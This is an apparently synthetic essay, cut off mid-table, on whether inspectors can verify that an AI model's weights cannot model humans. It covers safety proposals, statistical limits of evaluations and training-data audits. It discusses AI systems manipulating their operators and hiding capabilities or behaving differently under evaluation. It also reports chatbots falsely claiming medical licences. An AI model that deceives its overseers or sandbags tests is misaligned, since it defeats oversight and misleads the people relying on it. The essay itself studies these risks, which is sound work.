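# Verifying that an AI model's weights lack the capacity to model humans

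## Why keep models of people out of an AI, and what that would mean

Some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that would be strong in science and engineering but would contain little knowledge of people and be unable to reason about human minds. Such a system might be able to design a drug or prove a theorem but still lack what it would need to deceive the people running it. If several companies or governments agreed to build only systems of this kind, each would want to confirm that the others had kept to the agreement. That would require showing that a trained model lacks the ability to reason about human minds.

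Inspectors would examine a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined in layers, and each weight is the strength of a connection between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes; nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and it acquires broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. Some of this later training relies on human judges, who reward the outputs they prefer, and some uses "verifiable rewards", where a program checks whether a mathematical answer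 is correct or a piece of code works.

Today's leading models begin training on data from across the internet, much of it people writing about one another, so they learn a great deal about humans from the start. A "human model" is any internal representation a system uses to predict what people believe, want or do.

### Three versions of the proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described one version in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited goals its user gives it. Yudkowsky's genie would understand material objects and technology extremely well, but its designers would prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved ("whitelisted") class of models allows. The restriction also covers the minds of other AIs, and possibly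 the genie's own. Yudkowsky compares this to the behaviourist psychology of B. F. Skinner's day, when scientists avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads.

Yudkowsky sketched two ways to build such a genie. The first would detect when a problem it was working on was becoming one about minds, and would send it to the approved class of models. The second would never develop much capacity for modelling people. An inspector could look for a missing capacity only in the second design, because the first might have weights that support rich human models and a mechanism that holds them back.

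In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) proposed a research agenda rather than a specific design. They observed that nearly all practical work on AI safety relied on human models, usually because it trained systems on human approval, and they wanted more work on approaches that don't use such models. They also suggested steering AI development as a whole away from human models. They thought an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop them than one that learns from human text and video.

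The version closest to something an inspector could enforce is "STEM AI", which Evan Hubinger described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a model's internal workings, to make sure it was not considering anything outside that sandbox. Hubinger pointed out that a model that considers only technical matters could still create another model that considers other things.

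### The reasons for it

The most obvious worry is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its operators can predict their mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that human modelling sits "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

Their more original argument concerns what they call independent audits. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators run it on invented city data, read the designs and supporting arguments, and find them convincing. If the AI has no model of people, a design can look good mainly by being good. If it does model people, it can also win approval with a design suited to pleasing the operators. When a convincing bad design is easier to produce than a sound one, the operators should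 expect the convincing bad one. A design that looks good is therefore more likely to be good when the AI's knowledge is about transit than when it is about the operators. Kumar and Garrabrant compare an AI that models its operators to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because operators who reject every design with a visible flaw and then rebuild the system are selecting for flaws they cannot see. But they consider this pressure weaker than selection within training, because it acts between versions of the system and so much less often.

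Keeping models of people out of an AI also limits the damage from ordinary bugs. An AI that represents human values accurately but works against them because of a sign error would be even worse than one that mistakenly pursues puzzle solving without limit. An accurate representation of human values also gives outsiders something to threaten. In *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a piece of fiction that restates Yudkowsky's design principles, he imagines an AI that starts to consider what hostile aliens might want from it and alters its work to suit them. An AI that models no minds at all cannot begin to reason this way.

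The remaining reason is the moral concern that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be sentient. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of sentient beings that exist only inside a computation "mind crime." Kumar and Garrabrant add that, because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them may end up containing parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think the extra risk is small.

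By 2021 Garrabrant thought the strongest reason was one the original essay left out. He thought overseers might, with years of effort, learn to tell whether an AI was working on physics or modelling people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all modelling of people would therefore be easier to enforce. On this view, much of the proposal's appeal depends on someone being able to check that an AI complies.

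### The objections

Keeping models of people out of an AI would almost certainly make it less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that they do not know how to put such a system to good use, since someone must first turn a goal that people care about into a problem that makes no reference to people. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued more generally that each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours a system could have, and that the most useful systems take in and correctly interpret the most bits. A system that has taken in a great many of them understands people well, whatever its designers intended, so limiting its models of people also limits its usefulness.

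Paul Christiano, another researcher in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), commented on the Arbital entry that it "would be shocking" if developers accepted such a large loss for safety.

Hubinger answers the worry about usefulness by pointing to protein folding and nanotechnology, purely technical problems whose solutions could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Garrabrant treats it as an open question whether an AI could do superhuman science without relying on humans. Shah thinks it almost certainly could for some tasks, and gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structure. He doubts that the same holds for scientific reasoning in general, which a system can learn far more easily from humans than from scratch. Hubinger also concedes that a STEM AI could not help with alignment research, because its safety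 comes from never considering people or how to align an AI with them. It might produce powerful technology that makes unsafe AI easier to build, without improving our understanding of how to make AI safe.

So a technical model could well be worth having, but developers might still not choose it while rivals remained free to build general ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the same tension in current practice, where removing unwanted knowledge from training data can hinder commercial objectives. Both critics make an exception, Christiano for a very well coordinated world and Shah for strong global coordination. The proposal therefore makes most sense as an agreement, which would be worth little without verification.

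Christiano also doubted that keeping out models of people would make an AI safer. If an AI is under control until it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble in another way. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in his entry, since building a behaviorist genie would still require solving most of the problem of controlling such systems. The better answer is probably that nobody can be sure a system is free of bugs, and the very worst failures draw on information about people.

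Shah's point about oversight is more serious, because it concerns a conflict between two safety measures. When people check only a system's results, such as whether a proof is valid, the results need not reveal much about the people. But many safety researchers also want people to judge the reasoning behind the results, to catch bad reasoning early, and a system that learns from those judgements also learns about the people making them. Shah guessed that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (he said he had made the number up), but would add only about 1% in a sales system. Leaving human models out therefore means giving up a form of oversight that he expects to reduce risk considerably.

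Garrabrant answered that the two approaches carry different risks. A system that finds its own way of reasoning, with nobody judging the steps, may reason in ways that people cannot follow, while one that learns from its overseers may learn to manipulate them. He did not claim to know which risk is greater and wanted work on both. Verifiable rewards take the human judge out of training, but the first risk remains because nobody judges the reasoning.

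Shah also doubted that the safety case would hold for a system vastly more capable than people, though he mostly accepted it for one somewhat more capable. If a vastly more capable system had goals, it would have reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and might do so very quickly. An inspector could correctly report that its weights contained no model of humans and still miss this danger.

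### Four claims that "lacks the capacity" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

- **(a)** The model holds no facts about people and societies.
- **(b)** It cannot attribute beliefs and goals to others, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.
- **(c)** It cannot predict or influence human behaviour.
- **(d)** It could not acquire any of these cheaply.

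A model can satisfy (a) and fail (b). The network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) learned by watching simulated agents act in artificial environments that they could only partly see. It had no information about human societies, but it learned implicitly that an agent can hold a false belief about its surroundings, and with further training it could predict the agents' beliefs explicitly. How clearly it fails (b) is debatable. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) repeated the core experiments with a network of the same family and found accurate predictions, but attributed them mostly to patterns in the training data. About 10% of that data consisted of false-belief scenarios. An agreement that relied on (b) would have to specify whether such predictions count, or only some deeper representation of another's mind.

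Claim (c) can fail where (a) and (b) plausibly hold. In a "bandit" task, a person chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs are uncertain. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, trained a network on people's choices in a four-option version, and the network predicted those choices more accurately than two explicit models of how people decide. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, trained a network to predict a subject's next choice between two options, using data from 67 patients with unipolar or bipolar depression and 34 healthy people. Both networks learned from records of choices, and neither task requires knowing facts about society or attributing beliefs to anyone. Conversely, a model that had memorised the birth dates of every head of state, and could do nothing more with them, would fail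 (a) and satisfy (c).

A model could also satisfy (a), (b) and (c) on the day of the inspection and fail (d) a week later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples generated with state-of-the-art models. The comparison is loose, because such fine-tuning normally starts from models with broad pretraining, and the examples may largely have drawn out abilities the models already had. No published study has tested a large technical model for the absence of human models, so nobody knows how many examples such a model would need to learn to model people.

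Claim (d) is the most demanding because it implies the others. A model that already has an ability needs no further data or computation to acquire it. Claim (d) is also the vaguest until someone puts a number on "cheaply". The natural measure is recovery cost, the data and computation needed to bring the restricted model up to the level of an unrestricted one.

Different reasons for the proposal require different claims. Guarding against manipulation requires (c) for the present and (d) for the future. The audit argument requires a narrow part of (c), that the system does not know what its operators will approve. Mind crime and threats from hostile intelligences depend on how richly the system can model a mind, human or not, which is closer to what (b) covers. Garrabrant accepted that reasoning about agents in general is dangerous, though less so than reasoning about people. Claim (a) is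 the easiest to picture and matters mainly as a means to the other three.

All four are claims about weights. Developers commonly connect models to web search and other tools, so a model that satisfied (a) could still look up whatever it lacked.

### Why "none at all" may be the wrong standard

A strict reading of (a), (b) and (c) would probably rule out every useful model. A transit system exists to carry people, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. Yudkowsky never asked for an AI with no models of humans. The Arbital entry allows human models that are clearly not sapient, meaning that they are not themselves thinking beings. It also considers letting the genie represent its programmers' intentions in more detail, though not well enough to manipulate them. The fictional restatement in *corrigibility at some small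 length by dath ilan* forbids modelling other minds "in predictively-accurate detail" but still assumes that the AI has simple models of its operators.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an AI should model humans either very well or not at all, and that designers should probably choose between the two early. Shah preferred to think of human modelling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10.

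The little evidence available favours treating the capacity to model humans as a matter of degree. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, removing material from pretraining data may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text, and developers struggle to be sure they have removed every instance. Neither example concerns knowledge of people, but if the pattern carries over, a developer has a better chance of keeping a model's predictions of people below some level of detail than of removing all knowledge of them.

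A ceiling makes the inspector's job harder. Once an agreement permits some modelling of people, finding a human model in the weights no longer proves a breach, and the thick line that Garrabrant valued becomes a matter of degree. A single accuracy score would be a poor way to set the ceiling, because a model can score well and pose little danger. The bandit network that Fintz and colleagues trained beats explicit theories of human choice at its one task but would be of little use to a manipulator. A workable version of (c) would have to name the predictions it restricts, such as whether an operator will notice an error or believe a false explanation, and set a maximum level of success for each.

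## Why absence is harder to establish than a public product

A cruder agreement to keep AI technical could forbid companies from offering the public an assistant or companion that talks with people, rather than limit what weights contain. Such a product needs users, who can all see what it does, so one reproducible observation would prove a breach without anyone inspecting the weights.

A case from Pennsylvania shows that a regulator can gather evidence about a public product with little more than a free account. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened one on Character.AI, a site where people talk with chatbot characters. He searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry". When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes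 and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April. On 1 May 2026 the state sued the company, alleging the unlawful practice of medicine.

Anyone could have done the same. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter with no special access tried 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots and got false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers on five sites. Michigan Public (2026) reported Character.AI's defence that users should treat what its characters say as fiction and that it displays disclaimers. With this defence, the company disputes the law without denying that the chatbot produced the words.

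White reports that a character on Replika, one of the sites, at first said it couldn't give medical advice, and gave a false licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made no such claims under the same circumstances. One conversation showed that Replika's character would pose as a doctor, but a few conversations without such claims can't show that no prompt would make the other three do so.

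### A claim about every possible input

If a banned companion had millions of users, somebody would notice, so a lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that no such companion existed. A technical model may have no users outside the laboratory that trained it. If a few engineers use a model to design turbine blades, a lack of reports is almost no evidence that it can't model humans, because they never ask it about people.

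The claim that weights lack the capacity to model people covers every possible input, including questions in English, puzzles written in code, prompts that teach the task with worked examples, and strings of symbols nobody has thought to type. If an agreement also says that nobody could add the ability cheaply, the claim extends to modified versions of the model that don't exist yet. One clear success with any of these inputs or versions would refute the claim, so no single failure can prove it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) holds that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

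A model can also have an ability and not display it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is using it successfully. A model that fails a task may still have the competence to do it. A latent capability is one that the weights support but that ordinary use or testing does not reveal. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proved that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can answer as though it drew fewer, so behaviour alone cannot show that an uncooperative model is unable to draw a particular distinction.

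A complete count would avoid much of this problem. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of the population reports no burglaries, which is far better evidence that burglary is rare than the same report from 10%. But an inspector can't test anywhere near 99% of a model's possible inputs, and so has to take a sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are roughly 10^470 possible prompts of just 100 fragments.

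### What a thousand clean answers prove

Suppose an inspector draws questions at random from a very large pool and counts a "hit" whenever an answer reveals some ability to model people. Let *p* be the share of questions in the pool that would produce a hit. If the draws are independent, the chance that *n* questions produce no hits at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the hit rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

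(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. With 1,000 clean answers, it is 0.3%. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one inspection in twenty would come out clean. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the inspector had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

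Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in clinical trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174.

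Halving the bound takes twice as many questions. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean answers by Kaur's figures, and one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Kaur nonetheless argues against dismissing such tests, and the argument is good for common behaviour. If an ability appears on 1% of questions, 299 questions give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But an inspector can't conclude from a low hit rate that the ability is weak. A model that succeeds on 0.3% of a broad pool may succeed every time on one narrow kind of question, and anyone who discovers which kind can use the ability at will.

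The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is rarely true of real tests. Test writers often produce many questions from one template, and a model that fails one of them tends to fail the rest. If the questions come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's rough correction divides the number of questions by 3.4. The inspector's 1,000 questions then count as about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Repeated attempts at a single task are not independent trials either, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out about results published by AI companies. An expert who asks a hundred questions, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count, though that trial may reveal a great deal.

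### Why test questions are not a random sample

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the pool of questions the inspector drew from, and nobody has a pool that covers everything a model can do. People write the questions they can think of, often by adapting tests that psychologists devised for humans. The network in *Machine Theory of Mind* learned to recognize when simulated agents held false beliefs, but it did not read text, so testing it on a million English stories would not have revealed that ability.

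Kaur shows formally that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the rate of the tested behavior in another, unless some further assumption links them. To see how much two distributions can differ, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test sets represent deliberate attacks.

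For a technical model, even a perfect sample of ordinary use would not show what a hostile user or a dishonest developer could get out of the weights, which is the main concern. A developer who meant to cheat would also know which questions inspectors tend to ask. At best, an agreement could define a pool of questions, such as whether an operator will notice a given error, and have inspectors draw from it at random after the developer has handed over the weights. The bound would then apply only to questions in that pool.

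### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose that 10% of inspected models violate the agreement, and that a check flags 60% of the violators and mistakenly flags 1% of the compliant models. Out of 1,000 models, the check flags 60 of the 100 violators and 9 of the 900 compliant models, which leaves 40 violators among 931 clean results. A model with a clean result therefore has about a 4.3% chance of being in violation.

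A flag from the same check would raise the chance of violation from 10% to 87%, since 60 of the 69 flagged models are violators. A flag is much stronger evidence than a clean result, because it multiplies the odds of violation by 60, while a clean result divides them by only about 2.5.

Reducing false alarms would not make a clean result much more reassuring. Even with no false alarms, the chance of a violation after a clean result would be about 4.3%. That chance depends mainly on the share of violators the check catches and on how likely the inspectors thought a violation was before the check.

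| Share of violators the check catches | Chance of violation after a clean result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3% | 41% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 29% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

All of these figures assume a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two governments with different initial suspicions can reasonably disagree about whether the same clean result is good enough. Repeating the check may not bring them closer to agreement, because it could miss the same violators for the same reason. A different kind of check would help more, because it could catch violators that the first one misses.

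### Showing that the test can find something

The 60% in the example is invented. A real inspector would have to measure it by running the test on positive controls, which are cases where the capability is known to be present. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them, and that a clean result "cannot be weighed at all" without that number.

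*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes an experiment with AI systems that judge whether reported defects in computer code are real. One of these scorers correctly rejected all 24 false defects that the researchers had planted, and on that test alone it would have looked like an excellent judge. But it confirmed none of the six reports of real defects that the researchers had verified by hand. Another scorer confirmed all six and rejected all 56 of its false ones. Its six confirmations are still weak evidence, because the reports covered only three distinct claims, and a scorer that recognises just 60% of real defects would confirm all six about one time in twenty.

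A control also has to resemble the model under inspection. A test built from stories about people may detect the ability to model humans in a general chatbot but miss it in a model that handles mostly equations and code. A better control would be a model of the same size and design, trained on the same technical data plus a known amount of material about people. For large technical models, nobody yet knows what share of violators any existing test would catch. Even with a good control, the measured detection rate will be too high if the inspected model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation and the control does not.

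The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks one particular ability when it lacks nearly all of them. A model too weak to answer anything passes every test for absence. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested 27 models on finding security flaws in code and on reporting nothing when the flaw had already been fixed. Some basic models in IBM's Granite family could score well on the fixed code by not engaging with the task. Likewise, a small model trained on historical text may score zero on a modern test because it is weak in general, not because it lacks only the ability being tested.

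An inspector needs the model to fail for the right reason. *SoK* (2026), a study of how laboratories certify the security of products, applies this standard to devices. A device that rejects a faulty security certificate but reports an unrelated error has not passed. Similarly, a technical model may get a question about a person's outdated belief wrong because it can't follow a story. The inspector can check by asking a matching question about an outdated map, which requires the same reading and memory but involves no mind. If the model fails only the question about the person, the inspector has some evidence about its capacity to model humans, but very little if it fails both.

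### "Not found", "not there" and "below an agreed threshold"

"Not found" means that the inspector asked a particular set of questions, scored the answers in a particular way and recorded no hits. How strongly that suggests the capacity is absent depends on how many hits the inspector should have expected if the model had the capacity. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool was supposed to fail at random at fixed rates. At the three lowest rates, the researchers recorded no failures in any of 90 runs, because each run had at most 50 trials. When the true failure rate is one in 1,000, 50 trials will produce no failures 95% of the time.

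"Not there" describes the weights, across every input. No number of clean answers establishes it.

A test can show that a model's capacity to model humans is below an agreed threshold, provided that the agreement fixes the pool of questions and the scoring rule, and that a positive control has shown the test works. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for rare events in general: an unbroken run of clean trials can support the claim that a rate is below some tolerance, but not that it is zero. For a tolerance of 1%, the run has to be 299 trials long.

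However, a rule that allows no hits would be hard on honest developers. A model with a true hit rate of 0.5%, half the 1% threshold, would pass a 299-question test only about 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its rate would have to be about one-sixtieth of the threshold. A larger test that allows a few hits is fairer. With 3,000 independent questions and up to 20 hits allowed, a model exactly at the threshold would pass less than 5% of the time, and one at 0.5% would pass more than 90% of the time.

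## Auditing the training data

No number of clean answers can prove that a model lacks a capacity, so an inspector may want to audit the training data. The audit checks whether the text and code used to train the model are as technical as the developer says.

The auditor starts by listing every data source, along with its size, its origin and how the developer processed it. For a technical model, the list might include patents, code repositories, physics papers and simulation output.

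A keyword filter drops any document containing words on a list, such as "believes" or "customer". It takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it and get the same result. But it would discard papers on "belief propagation", an algorithm unrelated to people's beliefs, and keep a psychology experiment written in symbols. A classifier, a model that sorts documents into categories, can take context into account.

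*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) shows how a developer might use a language model to filter training data. The researchers wanted fine-tuning examples that would not tie a model to any particular date, so they had gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, classify each example and kept those it labelled "timeless". They describe the filter as removing anything that mentions real individuals, real-world events or pop culture, but they prompted gpt-5-nano to flag only facts that could become outdated. A sentence about Newton's birthplace could therefore pass, because it mentions a real individual but will never go out of date. An auditor who read only the description would misjudge what the filter removes.

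Human readers then read a random sample of what remains. Finally, the auditor searches the filtered corpus for passages that should not be there. Such a search can also reveal errors in a developer's records. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) searched the indexed training corpus of an open model, OLMo-2, for exact passages from the US Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes. It found none dated after 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff date in the model's documentation. It also tested two scores meant to show, from a model's responses alone, whether the model saw a given document in training, but the scores sorted documents by era and type instead. An auditor therefore needs the corpus itself and some proof that it is the one the developer used.

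### Where people turn up in technical text

Leaving out novels, newspapers and social media is easy. It is much harder to remove people from the technical text that remains.

| Kind of text | How people appear in it | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems and logic puzzles | Characters who know different things | That someone can believe what is false |
| Code comments and commit messages (notes that programmers attach to each change) | Explanations, warnings, apologies | What programmers intend and where they slip |
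| Author lists, acknowledgements, citations | Names, employers, rivalries | Who works with whom |
| Ergonomics and accident reports | Measurements of reach, attention and error | When an operator will miss a warning |
| Medicine | Symptoms, placebo effects, refusals of treatment | How patients feel and respond |
| Economics | Choices, incentives, expectations | What people want and how they react |

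A developer can remove author lists with a short program and lose almost nothing. Logic puzzles are harder to filter. In one well-known family, each player sees every hat but their own and must work out the colour of their own hat from what the others say or don't say. A filter could easily class such a puzzle as pure mathematics, but solving it requires reasoning about what other people know.

Ergonomics is probably the hardest case. Ergonomists measure how likely operators are to notice an error, which is the kind of prediction an agreement would restrict. But a model trained on none of their work would be worse at designing a cockpit or a control room. The developer and the inspectors would have to settle cases like these in a written rule before running a filter. Otherwise they would measure the filter's errors against different standards.

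### What the law makes developers disclose

Current law would give an inspector part of the inventory and little else. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

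The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what AI providers must disclose about their training data. They report the amount of text in one of three bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A technical corpus of 1 trillion tokens would therefore fall in the same band as one of 2 billion. Providers also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content, with a shorter list for small firms. For commercially licensed data, they need only say that they have some and whether it is text, images or something else. They don't have to give the exact mix of sources or say how much of the content is about people. The notice also rules out checks by the EU's AI Office on whether a provider used specific content, which is the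 check an inspector would most want.

Few companies had published the required summaries of their training data before enforcement began. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The AI Office now has stronger tools than these summaries, because it can demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Martino Lena objects that providers still partly set their own criteria for what counts as safe. A corpus audit would have the same weakness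 if the developer decided what "about people" means.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers 12 topics, listed in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an archived copy of the current text. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, give the number of data points (a range will do), and say whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. The developer of a technical model would therefore have to reveal that it had filtered out data about people, but not how much the filter missed. Developers must also say whether the data include personal information, but this is a poor guide for an inspector because an engineer's email address counts as personal information and a short story about an invented family does not.

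The first disclosures under the California law have been vague. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites OpenAI's, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a description that would fit nearly any large chatbot. xAI is trying to have the law blocked. A federal judge refused in March 2026, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The duty to disclose remains in force. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Developers would surely make the same objection to an audit that gave access to the whole corpus, so the auditors would probably have to keep what they saw confidential.

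The EU's law also applies only to models placed on the European market, and California's only to systems available to the public in California. Neither would cover a technical model that its developer used only in-house.

### What a very good filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer hands over all of its training data, a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, and 5% of them, or 50 billion, are about people. A filter that catches 99% of that material misses 500 million tokens. At the usual rate of about three words per four tokens, that is about 3,750 books of 100,000 words each.

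These books make up about 0.05% of the filtered corpus, so they would be hard to find by reading. If documents are of equal length and each leftover document is entirely about people, a reader who samples 1,000 documents at random has a 59% chance of seeing no leftover documents, and would need to sample about 5,700 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the references to people are single sentences scattered through engineering papers, more documents contain some, but the reader has to read every page closely.

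The auditor also needs evidence for the 99% figure. As a positive control, the auditor can plant passages known to be about people and count how many get through. If the filter catches all 300 of 300 planted passages, the 3/*n* rule puts its miss rate below 1%, but 500 million tokens could still get through. Lowering that to 5 million would require the filter to catch 30,000 planted passages without a miss. The planted passages would also have to resemble the difficult cases, such as tables of pilots' reaction times, which a filter could miss even if it caught every love letter.

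Two filters that each catch 99% would leave only 5 million tokens if their errors were independent, but if one classifier mistakes a hat puzzle for pure mathematics, the other probably will too. A stricter filter may also discard useful material. If it wrongly removes 2% of the technical text, the developer loses 19 billion useful tokens.

The 5% and 99% figures are invented. No developer appears to have published an error rate for a filter that removes people from technical text, and nobody knows how much a model could learn about people from 500 million tokens. There is better evidence from a related problem, researchers' attempts to exclude everything written after a certain date.

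### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained language models only on historical text, partly to test whether a model can predict events or make discoveries that came after its sources. These "vintage" models show how well careful developers can keep out a category of text, and how well a test detects text they failed to exclude. They are not direct evidence on whether a model can lack the capacity to model humans, because old books contain a lot of knowledge about people.

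In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a model with 13 billion weights, described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They had trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They knew of two main ways later text could get in: modern documents with the wrong date, and modern introductions or footnotes in old books. To catch both, they filtered the corpus with a classifier they built to detect anachronisms in each document's n-grams (short word sequences).

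The filter missed some later text, although the announcement calls vintage models "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. The announcement attributes this answer to the model with 13 billion weights in a caption, but to an earlier version with 7 billion in the text. The larger model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

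Levine and colleagues found that modern knowledge can also enter when old books are converted from page images into text. Modern AI systems do this more accurately than older software, but they also tend to insert modern facts that are not on the page. A developer of a technical model who used a general chatbot to clean up scanned papers would run the same risk, whether the cleaning came before or after the filter. The EU template would probably not reveal this, since its section on AI-generated training data leaves out the use of AI to clean or enrich data.

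Modern influence also entered after pretraining. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to follow instructions using etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other period sources. They then trained it further using ratings of its answers by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average rating on a separate set of prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on its conversations with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that AI feedback inevitably makes a model's behaviour less true to its period, and report that the smaller version came out of this stage "speaking in listicles".

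Training on AI feedback could undo much of the filtering for a technical model. Anthropic's models learned from vast amounts of human writing, and a model trained on their ratings learns to produce what they rate highly. An auditor could read the entire pretraining corpus and find no trace of this influence, but the EU template does require developers to disclose the use of AI feedback in training.

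### What the leaks looked like from inside the corpus

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, June 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights. Its corpus holds 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. The researchers used rules to remove library stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and other modern additions.

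They were stricter than talkie's developers about fine-tuning. Every word in a training answer had to come from a passage written before the cutoff or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and a program discarded answers that broke the rule. A modern AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus, still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed. A technical developer could similarly allow only words from approved sources. The filter would then not have to recognise every way of mentioning people, but a hat puzzle written in permitted words would still pass.

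To test the result, the researchers collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They dropped descriptions that gave away the year, then events that a modern Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could not identify and date correctly, leaving 1,744. They asked each historical model whether it knew of the event, what it was and when it happened, and Gemini scored the answers by two standards. The strict standard requires the right year and some correct information not given in the question, while the relaxed standard requires only the extra information. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff shows that the model can recall history, and one about a later event suggests a leak.

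| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict / relaxed | Later events recalled, strict / relaxed | Later events tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
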